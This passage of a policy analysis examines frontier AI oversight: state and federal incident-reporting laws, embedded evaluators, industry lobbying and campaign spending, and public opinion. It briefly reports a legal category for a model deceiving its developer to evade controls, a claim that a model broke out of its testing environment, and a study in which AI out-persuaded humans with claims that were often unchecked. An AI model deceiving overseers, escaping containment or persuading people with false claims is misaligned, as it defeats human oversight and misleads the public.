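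California's version covers every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The first two are theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, where a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

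| Version | Position in December 2026 | Can a near miss count? | Deadline | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | 72 hours | A share of the cost of training the model |
| SB 53, California | In force | Only for deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Starts January 2027 | Only for deception | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
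| SB 315, Illinois | Starts January 2027 | Only for deception | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Great American AI Act draft | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Yes, but not for deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per day |
| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Yes | To be confirmed in the revised text | $1 million per violation per day |

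When Representative Erin Houchin helped introduce the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, she said one of the country's most advanced AI systems "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). If a model escaped in this way and reached outside computers but nobody was hurt, SB 1047 would probably have given the developer three days to report it. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a loss of control without injury unless the model also used deception of the kind the law describes. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the escape, because its summary lists loss of control without mentioning injury.

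Aviation regulators learn most from near misses because near misses far outnumber crashes. A rule that applies only after someone is injured loses most of that information, and for catastrophic risks it may lose all of it until it is too late. A vague duty to report near misses could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports, but legislators could have dealt with this by requiring evidence of higher risk instead of a casualty, as the deception clause does.

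Verification is the weakest part of California's scheme. The Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from companies and the public, and the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report. Neither has inspectors inside the companies, so a violation will normally come to light only if an employee or outsider speaks up. McCubbins and Schwartz call this "fire alarm" oversight. The reports are confidential, but the public will get an annual anonymised summary starting in 2027. New York has put its scheme under a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers, so the office may question companies more rigorously.

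A $1 million fine matters mainly as a public finding of fault, because it is 0.002 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but its maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for the same company.

These differences would make floor preemption hard to apply. If the final federal bill kept the June draft's 15-day deadline, New York's 72-hour rule would be stricter about time but looser about which incidents count. Deciding whether New York's rule is "more protective" might take years of litigation.

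### Assessors by invitation

In late 2026, outsiders got more access to two frontier developers than any of these laws would have given them. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to an employee's, and likened them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions, and it gives other evaluators less access and weaker rights to publish.

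OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

The access has been worthwhile. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research appeared on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations for future models as the reason, so METR's work may or may not have prompted the statement. Securities law makes a company liable to investors for false statements in such a filing.

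METR has less power over Anthropic than bank examiners have over a bank. Examiners have a statutory right to enter. The bank cannot choose the examiner, limit the questions or end the visit when relations sour, and obstructing an examination is a crime. If examiners find something dangerous, their agency can order the bank to stop. METR can only write a report, and its access depends on Anthropic's continued consent. A new chief executive or a bad quarter could change the terms. Even an honest assessor may hesitate to fight over wording if it could lose next year's access.

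Companies also choose whether to send invitations. A developer with something to hide can decline and lose only a little reputation, whereas a legal duty applies to every developer. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to let a licensed assessor see unredacted records at any time. An assessor who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the government within 72 hours. The developer would still hire the assessor, which creates a conflict of interest that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would also face.

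In other respects METR's position is better than a bank examiner's. METR publishes its reports, while bank examination reports are secret. Legally required audits can also be shallow, as New York City's audits of hiring software have been. The voluntary agreements started within weeks, while Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028. If legislators require equally deep access by law, the agreements will have served as a trial run. If companies instead cite the agreements as proof that no law is necessary, the public will have received some very good reports but will have no right to further ones.

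### How far three years can go

Of the three views, persistence fits this record best. Governments added duties, cut some back and argued throughout about who had the authority. The Italian case alone is enough to show that the lower limit, a decade without consequences, has not been met so far.

Supporters of the settlement view can point to how similar American frontier AI laws have become. California, New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the federal bill all use the same computing threshold and much the same safety frameworks, and Congress has moved from debating whether to have such duties to debating which level of government should set them. A settlement would begin in roughly this way, but the agreement might also exist because the duties demand little of developers.

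The best evidence for the erosion view comes from rules about discrimination. Colorado replaced its law, and Europe postponed most of its duties for high-risk systems. ABC News reports that state legislators have generally stepped back from holding developers responsible for bias. Over the same period, reporting duties for catastrophic risks spread, so whether oversight weakened or grew depends on the harm being measured. One plausible explanation is that frontier laws are less expensive to comply with. They require a handful of rich companies to provide documents that many of them already write, while discrimination laws require thousands of employers and lenders to change how they make decisions.

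None of this separates a lasting pattern from an early stage. Suppose that someone thinks settlement and persistence equally likely, and that the chance of seeing three years like these is 90 per cent if a settlement is coming and 95 per cent if dispute will last. After seeing them, the probability of persistence rises from 50 per cent to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 51 per cent

The figures are invented, but any reasonable ones give a similarly small change. In 1909, three years after the first general American drug statute, an observer could not have known whether the law would ever require proof that drugs were safe. That requirement came in 1938. AI law in the United States has been through one change of president, and only one of the state laws on frontier AI is in force.

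The number of AI laws enacted is a poor substitute for tracking how oversight develops over time. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 passed, according to Broadband Breakfast. The group uses such numbers to argue that companies face an unmanageable patchwork, but a supporter of regulation could use them to argue that the states are handling the issue. Colorado's law counts as one law both before and after the legislature removed most of its testing requirements. The FRONTIER Act in its original form would have displaced three state laws with one federal law, lowering the total while adding a power to suspend dangerous models. A count of enacted laws also leaves out the Utah bill that died after a letter from Washington.

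The first data on the laws' effects will come in 2027, with California's first summary of reported incidents. If it shows no incidents, there will be at least three possible explanations: nothing went wrong, things went wrong without injuring anyone, or a company did not report an incident.

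## Studies of who shapes AI rules

Several AI rules have ended up weaker than they began. New York cut the fines in its RAISE Act, Colorado replaced its discrimination law, and the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Parts of the industry welcomed all three changes, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard that does not prove the industry caused them. Researchers have started to examine how companies try to influence AI policy, from written comments to campaign money. They have learned a good deal about what companies do, but much less about how that changed officials' decisions.

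### Evidence in public comments

When a US federal agency plans a rule or wants advice, it opens a public file called a docket, where anyone can submit comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses these comments to look for "information capture", in which well-resourced companies gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material.

The researchers searched for notices about AI and kept 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that had all led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. They dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and removed duplicates from mass campaigns, which left 2,664.

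A language model then extracted the citations from each comment. To check it, the researchers marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. The model found between 81 and 90 per cent of them, depending on the type, and about four fifths of the citations it extracted were correct. The researchers sorted the cited sources into research articles, government documents, legal sources and websites, and compared commenters, controlling for comment length.

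| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Trade association | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

*Rates relative to business. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.*

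Businesses sent the most comments, 709, but cited less than any other kind of organisation. For every 100 websites they cited, they cited roughly 17 research articles and six legal sources. Self-citation was common in every group. Just over half of the commenters cited their own work at least once, and 38 organisations made 55 per cent of all such citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

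Companies' comments contain less technical evidence than other people's, when they should contain more if companies were overwhelming agencies with it. Tran and colleagues therefore find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. That conclusion is sound but needs one adjustment, because trade associations often represent the same companies and cited the law over three times as often as businesses did. Companies may leave the legal argument to their associations, in which case a count of companies' own comments understates what the industry submitted.

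A commenter who cites few sources can also have a lot of influence. A developer describing its own unreleased model has no published paper to cite, and the agency cannot independently check the description. The study excludes extra attachments, where companies may put long reports, and it cannot cover private meetings. It also does not test whether any final text changed, since many dockets never produced a regulation.

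Even a reply from the agency would be weak evidence that a comment influenced a rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text stayed the same. Love thinks that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court, and that they often cite well-resourced groups whose advice they reject.

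The "honest brokers" of the title are experts who widen a policymaker's choices, whereas advocates narrow them. Tran and colleagues class civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of source. But a campaign group can cite many kinds of source in support of a single demand, and the researchers did not record which policies the comments favoured.

### What senators heard

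In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped statements by theme and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it because otherwise China will.

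The belief that AI development is inevitable was the most directly relevant to policy. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Legislators who think a slowdown is impossible don't have to decide whether it would be wise. Senators also dropped some of the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

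It is less clear that the senators got these beliefs from the industry. Leach quotes William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. The boldest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has signed a call for a pause. The senators and the industry could both have picked up ideas that were already common in Washington.

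Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but eight of the 21 were serving technology executives. The count rises if it includes academics with company ties and former employees, some of whom came to criticise their old employers. In one place Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, which doesn't match the total of 21. Shared beliefs may also be correct. Leach dismisses much of the talk about AI's potential as hype, but AI has advanced enormously since 2023, and a senator who expected that was not necessarily swayed by lobbying.

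Later legislation departed in part from the industry's framing. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked the Senate for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. California, New York and Illinois later regulated the developers of the most powerful models, while Colorado weakened a law about particular uses. The hearings may have helped make a pause unthinkable, but they did not determine which rules passed.

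### Influence in private

Public testimony can also mislead about what companies want. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The paper is based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including a current and a former congressional staff member, academics and people at think tanks. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

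The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. In 13, they named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and in ten, influence over academic research through funding and access to computing power. In nine, they mentioned companies withholding or selectively releasing information. Experts named donations and gifts in only four interviews, and mentioned swamping officials with information in only one.

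Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the older worry that large companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors. Most also thought US policy on general-purpose AI had not yet been captured, but they were interviewed in January and February 2024, when little such policy existed.

Tran and colleagues' results support the experts' view that companies were not relying on floods of information, at least in formal comments. Leach's transcripts contain many attempts at agenda-setting, though they come from the same period and may have shaped the experts' opinions. The experts' low ranking of donations is now out of date, although one of them did single out a 2023 announcement by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology. The firm's two founders later each gave $25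 million to a political campaign network.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues have since compiled a larger catalogue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched news coverage of major international AI events for techniques familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries and identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. This supports the claim that AI companies use a wide range of established methods. The catalogue cannot show which methods work, and news articles are a poor guide to how often companies use each one, because reporters hear about public summits more easily than private phone calls.

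Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023. Industry had hired 85 per cent of them. The count predates the fight over preemption and the state laws on frontier AI. One expert said that 77 per cent of the AI meetings that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry. Officials drafting a technical law need to talk to the companies it covers, so some imbalance is normal, but one this large gives companies many more chances to correct a draft before others see it.

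### Campaign money on both sides

In the 2026 US elections, AI money supported both stricter and looser regulation. Most of it came through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that another circulated figure, $250 million, combines AI and cryptocurrency money, with about $170 million coming from cryptocurrency.

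Leading the Future, the larger of the two main AI super PAC networks, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that super PACs on both sides also spent money in state elections.

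Mancur Olson's theory predicts that companies will organise and the public will not, but it does not predict that one AI company will fund the campaign to regulate the others. This split makes it harder for the industry to dictate terms, which supports the persistence view. However, voters who want strict rules now depend partly on a company that could withdraw its funding.

The two networks fought hardest in June's Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026) analysed campaign finance records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. That was 42 per cent of the two networks'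 primary spending, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Bores lost, although his supporters had spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's opposition to Bores did not keep a supporter of regulation from winning. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had made AI a more prominent issue.

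The networks mostly avoided close races in the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost.

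The spending before the election also leaned towards one party. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million backing Republicans and $11 million backing Democrats, excluding groups that do not have to report their donors. AI-sceptical groups spent about $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Democrats won both houses that year, so a network that backed more Republicans was likely to do badly regardless of its ads' content. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly attributes the Democratic victories to anger over data centres, a different issue from who may regulate AI models.

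Win rates are not a useful measure either. White gives the example of Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, which advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. A group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are already likely to win.

There is no good evidence that AI money changed who won, in either direction. Graham might have lost by more without it. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

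The money may have had more effect on people who were not on the ballot. White argues that the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came largely from legislators' fear of it, and the same could apply to AI. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent attacking Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and nobody would notice a bill that was never introduced. Researchers could check whether legislators who faced this spending, or expected to, later introduced fewer AI bills than similar colleagues. The new members of Congress have not yet cast any votes. The first sign is contrary to Leading the Future's goal, since Lori Trahan offered, sixteen days after the election, to protect stricter state laws. But a Democratic victory would probably have had that effect without any AI money.

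### Who knows enough to regulate

Companies' most durable advantage may be that regulators need their knowledge. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson divides the problem into two deficits, the first of which is a lack of expert staff. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in April 2025 "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" and found that uncompetitive pay made it hard to recruit and keep specialists. Its report concerned the use of AI to catch fraud and mistaken payments, but an AI regulator would hire from the same pool.

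The second deficit is a lack of facts that only the companies have, such as how users behave and how engineers adjust a system after release. Hiring cannot fix this, because even a former AI researcher in a government office does not know what a developer saw in last week's tests unless the developer is required to disclose it. A legal right of access would help with this deficit, as better pay would with the first.

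Expert advice also affects what officials want to do. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details, where they have more data and usually win. Companies sometimes help pay for technical advisers inside government, and the same person said that such advisers make the most extreme regulation less likely. The public gains if the advisers are stopping unworkable rules, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they are doing that or have absorbed the industry's view of what is reasonable.

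Dickinson's main example is California's consumer privacy law of 2018. A property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had funded a strict privacy proposal that was heading for a public vote. Legislators rushed through their own law to prevent the vote, relying partly on lobbyists' language that softened the requirements. Large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. Dickinson concludes that the real choice is between no new law and whatever law Google would like.

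His own account supports a less bleak conclusion, since he accepts that the law meaningfully expanded people's rights and led other places to consider similar ones. Industry influence had weakened that law, but in 2020 California's voters approved a stronger version, again with Mactaggart's backing. It won back some of what the public had lost and created a dedicated privacy agency.

Dickinson would rather leave AI to courts applying general law on fraud, negligence and contracts. Courts have one great advantage, the power to make a company hand over documents. But a judge has no more technical training than a regulator, and a court can act only after somebody notices the harm and sues.

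### Would a central regulator make it worse?

The policy analyst Dean Ball also distrusts regulators, partly for a different reason. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts that officials tend to defer to the companies they regulate, but he also expects other groups to pressure them. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and journalists, who are among the best-organised groups in American politics. A single agency with power over general-purpose models would give all of them one place to apply pressure. Lawyers, for example, could ask it to require a licensed lawyer to review any legal advice from a chatbot.

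That could turn the agency against the public interest by making useful services expensive or unavailable, though it would not be regulatory capture in the usual sense, because lawyers are not the industry being regulated. Ball thinks such conflicts are political and belong in legislatures. He also doubts that Congress would fund the agency properly. The office that enforces export controls on AI chips has had support from both parties but, by his account, still lacks the money and computer systems to do its job.

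Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's scheme, his is voluntary. A developer that joined and met a higher standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

The weakness of Ball's proposal is that it gives up one form of oversight before anyone knows whether the replacement works. If a certifier were too lenient, victims of misuse would lose their claim against the developer and get little in return. Ball includes safeguards against lenient certifiers, but they rely on government supervision, and he doubts the government supervises well. He wants legislatures to settle the political conflicts, but lobbyists and super PACs concentrate their efforts there. He also concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes hired capable people despite government pay and procedures.

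His warning about a single point of pressure is still a prediction because the United States has never had a central AI regulator. The warning is a reason to give such an agency a narrow task, such as preventing catastrophic harm, where lawyers and teachers have no special stake.

### Testing one exemption for capture

Carpenter and Moss's standard can be applied to a provision critics often mention, the EU AI Act's partial exemption for open-source models, whose weights anyone may download and reuse. Most developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Open-source developers are exempt from this requirement unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. All open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

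Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped found Mistral, a French company that released open models and wanted lighter rules. Two of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues raised his case independently. He had been known in office as a critic of the technology industry, but at Mistral he lobbied for an exemption that would benefit the company.

| What a claim of capture must show | Evidence on the exemption | Met? |
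|---|---|---|
| What the public interest required | Documentation helps regulators trace faults. Open models help researchers and smaller competitors. Nobody has measured which matters more. | No |
| A shift away from it and towards the industry | The final text is weaker than the European Parliament's 2023 version, which covered open models, but stronger than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no specific duties for general-purpose models. | Partly |
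| Deliberate and effective action by the industry | Mistral had a motive and lobbied. France, Germany and Italy also argued against binding rules for such models, and non-profit groups wanted an exemption too. | Action yes, effect unproved |

The first requirement is the hardest to meet for any AI rule. Wei and colleagues asked their experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve and got 14 different goals. The exemption will look like good policy to someone who puts competition first and like a loophole to someone who puts accountability first.

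The second depends on which draft one takes as the starting point. The third could in principle be settled with dated drafts, records of meetings and the negotiators' notes. These might show that Mistral's wording reached the final text through French officials, or that France had decided to protect its AI companies before Mistral asked. The existing evidence proves that a company with a former minister on its side tried to weaken the law and got part of what it wanted, but it does not show what France would have argued for if Mistral had not lobbied.

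## What experiments and surveys show about public pressure

Industry influence on AI rules would do less lasting damage if the public reliably pushed back. All three views of oversight depend on whether it will. Contested oversight can last only if voters get angry often enough to restore some of the oversight that companies have weakened. It can become settled only if agreement on the core duties is broad and firm enough that parties stop attacking them. People who expect oversight to erode think public pressure will fade, or that companies and governments will learn to manage it.

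### Most Americans want more rules

Several recent surveys asked Americans about regulating AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey, and *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports one by Gallup. Two more surveys come from organisations with political positions. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, published *The AI Safety Majority*.

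| Survey | Date and sample | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, from Labow | September 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, right pace 27%, too slowly 8% |
| Pew, from Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026, 5,119 adults | How confident are you that the US government can regulate AI effectively? | Little or no confidence 67% |
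| Gallup, from Vigers and Lall | 2025, US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%, go fast 9%, unsure 11% |
| Navigator Research | October 2026, Americans | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | More 66%, less 12% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% |

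These questions measure different things, since someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a new law. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they didn't have to give anything up to agree. Gallup's question is better because it includes a trade-off. However, it doesn't specify which rules, and people tend to favour keeping whatever a question describes as already in place.

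The AI Policy Institute got its lopsided result by asking voters to choose between standards and no regulation at all, a position few people defend. Voters also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems, by 66 per cent to 21. When the only choices were a temporary ban and no rules, 63 per cent chose the ban. The percentages depend on the options offered, but no regulation lost in both comparisons that included it.

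Support for regulation also extends to people who like AI. Navigator found that 62 per cent of frequent AI users want more regulation. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 43 per cent of those who expected AI's impact to be "very positive" still thought the government had done too little.

The public is divided over who should regulate AI. Voters in a Fox News poll split almost evenly between the technology industry itself (28 per cent), state governments (26) and Congress (24), with 11 per cent choosing the president. Navigator let people pick three bodies they trusted and got a different ranking, with independent experts first at 48 per cent and a new federal agency second at 33. Annenberg found that a bare majority, 52 per cent, favoured federal over state leadership, which is the central issue in the preemption debate. Politicians on either side of that debate can therefore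 truthfully claim public support for AI rules.

Trust in the regulator also depends on who is in office. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats. Democrats now want more regulation than Republicans do but have less faith in the government that would carry it out. If this pattern continues, each time the presidency changes parties, the losing party's supporters will become the ones who trust the regulator less.

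American opinion is also a poor guide to public pressure in other countries. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of US adults said in June 2025 that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Pew found less concern in many of the 24 other countries it surveyed. The question asked how people feel about AI, not about laws governing it, and a less worried public might trust its regulators more or pay them less attention.

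### Wanting a rule and voting for it

Broad support changes little if hardly anyone acts on it. Suppose 66 per cent of voters want a stricter rule and 12 per cent want a looser one, and that 2 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second would switch their vote over the issue. A legislator who backs the stricter rule would gain 1.3 per cent of the electorate and lose 1.8 per cent, a net loss even though supporters of the rule outnumber opponents by more than five to one.

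People seem to care less about AI when pollsters ask them to choose between issues. Another Fox News poll asked roughly 1,000 registered voters about AI regulation on its own, and they saw it as urgent. Navigator instead asked people to name the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Only 21 per cent included AI, against 61 per cent for inflation, 44 per cent for jobs and the economy and 41 per cent for healthcare. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) likewise reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities.

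Still, 21 per cent puts AI level with crime and taxes, and it is three times the 7 per cent of December 2025. Most of the rise came late, from 11 per cent in August to 16 in September and 21 in October. A surge of roughly this kind could be the start of Anthony Downs's attention cycle, in which public interest later fades, or of a lasting change in what voters care about. The rise also coincided with an election campaign in which AI money paid for a lot of advertising. A poll in October 2027, with no federal election near, would be better evidence of whether the change will last.

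People feel more strongly about data centres. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their own area, and 48 per cent strongly oppose one. Residents can see a data centre and go to a planning meeting about it, but there is no such meeting about a model's safety tests. Their opposition could spread to the models themselves, or local officials could satisfy it with stricter planning rules that leave developers' other duties unchanged.

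Voters also have no obvious party to turn to. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither to do a good job. Either party could still win over this last group, but until one does, an official who neglects AI oversight has little to fear from them.

Public concern about AI seems to reach federal policymakers on some issues but not others. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* compared the timing of public discussion of AI with the timing of policymakers' own messages about it. Public discussion tended to come first when it was about AI's economic side, but not when it was about ethics. This timing cannot prove influence, because the same news might reach the public first and officials a little later. If the public does influence policymakers in this way, fear of losing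 jobs will get a faster response than concern about unfair treatment by a hiring program.

### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

An experiment can get closer to cause and effect. In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of those in the United States. Their study, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), tested whether stories attract policymakers' attention as well as expert information does, even on a technical subject.

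The researchers randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions of the email. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral facts and a link to a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics. All invited the legislator to a webinar that December. The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended the webinar.

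Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 per cent, close enough for Schiff and Schiff to call them equally effective. Both figures are relative, so the absolute change may be small. For example, if 5 in every 100 offices had responded to the control emails, 6.4 would have responded to expert information and 6.7 to stories.

Ethical and economic messages did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, report that this held in both parties. This seems at odds with the finding that federal attention does not follow public talk about ethics. But the two studies covered different levels of government, and a legislator may be willing to read about ethics without raising it. Legislatures in states with little earlier experience of AI policy engaged more,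 as did those with longer sessions and more staff, though offices with few staff probably needed the help most.

A click shows that someone in the office, quite possibly an aide, was curious enough to follow a link. An opponent of regulation might click to see what the other side is saying. Schiff and Schiff did not track legislators' opinions, bills or votes, and early attention often produces no later action. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four field experiments on lobbying in two state legislatures and found no effects. Those results are consistent with Schiff and Schiff's, since getting someone to open a fact sheet is much easier than changing their position.

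The advantage of stories may also vary with the subject and the audience. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five similar trials on substance use, in which researchers wrote to legislators who had already taken up the issue. The AI email went out in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when few state legislators had heard much about AI. The same email today would compete with hundreds of bills, paid lobbyists and the threat of super PAC money. The 2021 email also came from a think tank, and the experiment did not test pressure from angry constituents, which might work better.

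### Could AI weaken the public's judgement?

Public pressure helps oversight only if people can form a reasonable view of what AI companies are doing. People can now get information about this from the companies' own products, which are very persuasive when someone uses them for that purpose.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI models and people were in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. Cash prizes went up to £1,000.

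People who talked to a debater moved 8.3 points towards the position being argued, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated. Professional canvassers moved people 6.9 points, ordinary people 4.7, and the AI models about 13. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote and how quickly. It answered almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. When more of the claims were false, participants were hardly any more likely to suspect the persuader of making things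 up. This is discouraging for a debate about AI safety, where even specialists often cannot check a developer's claims.

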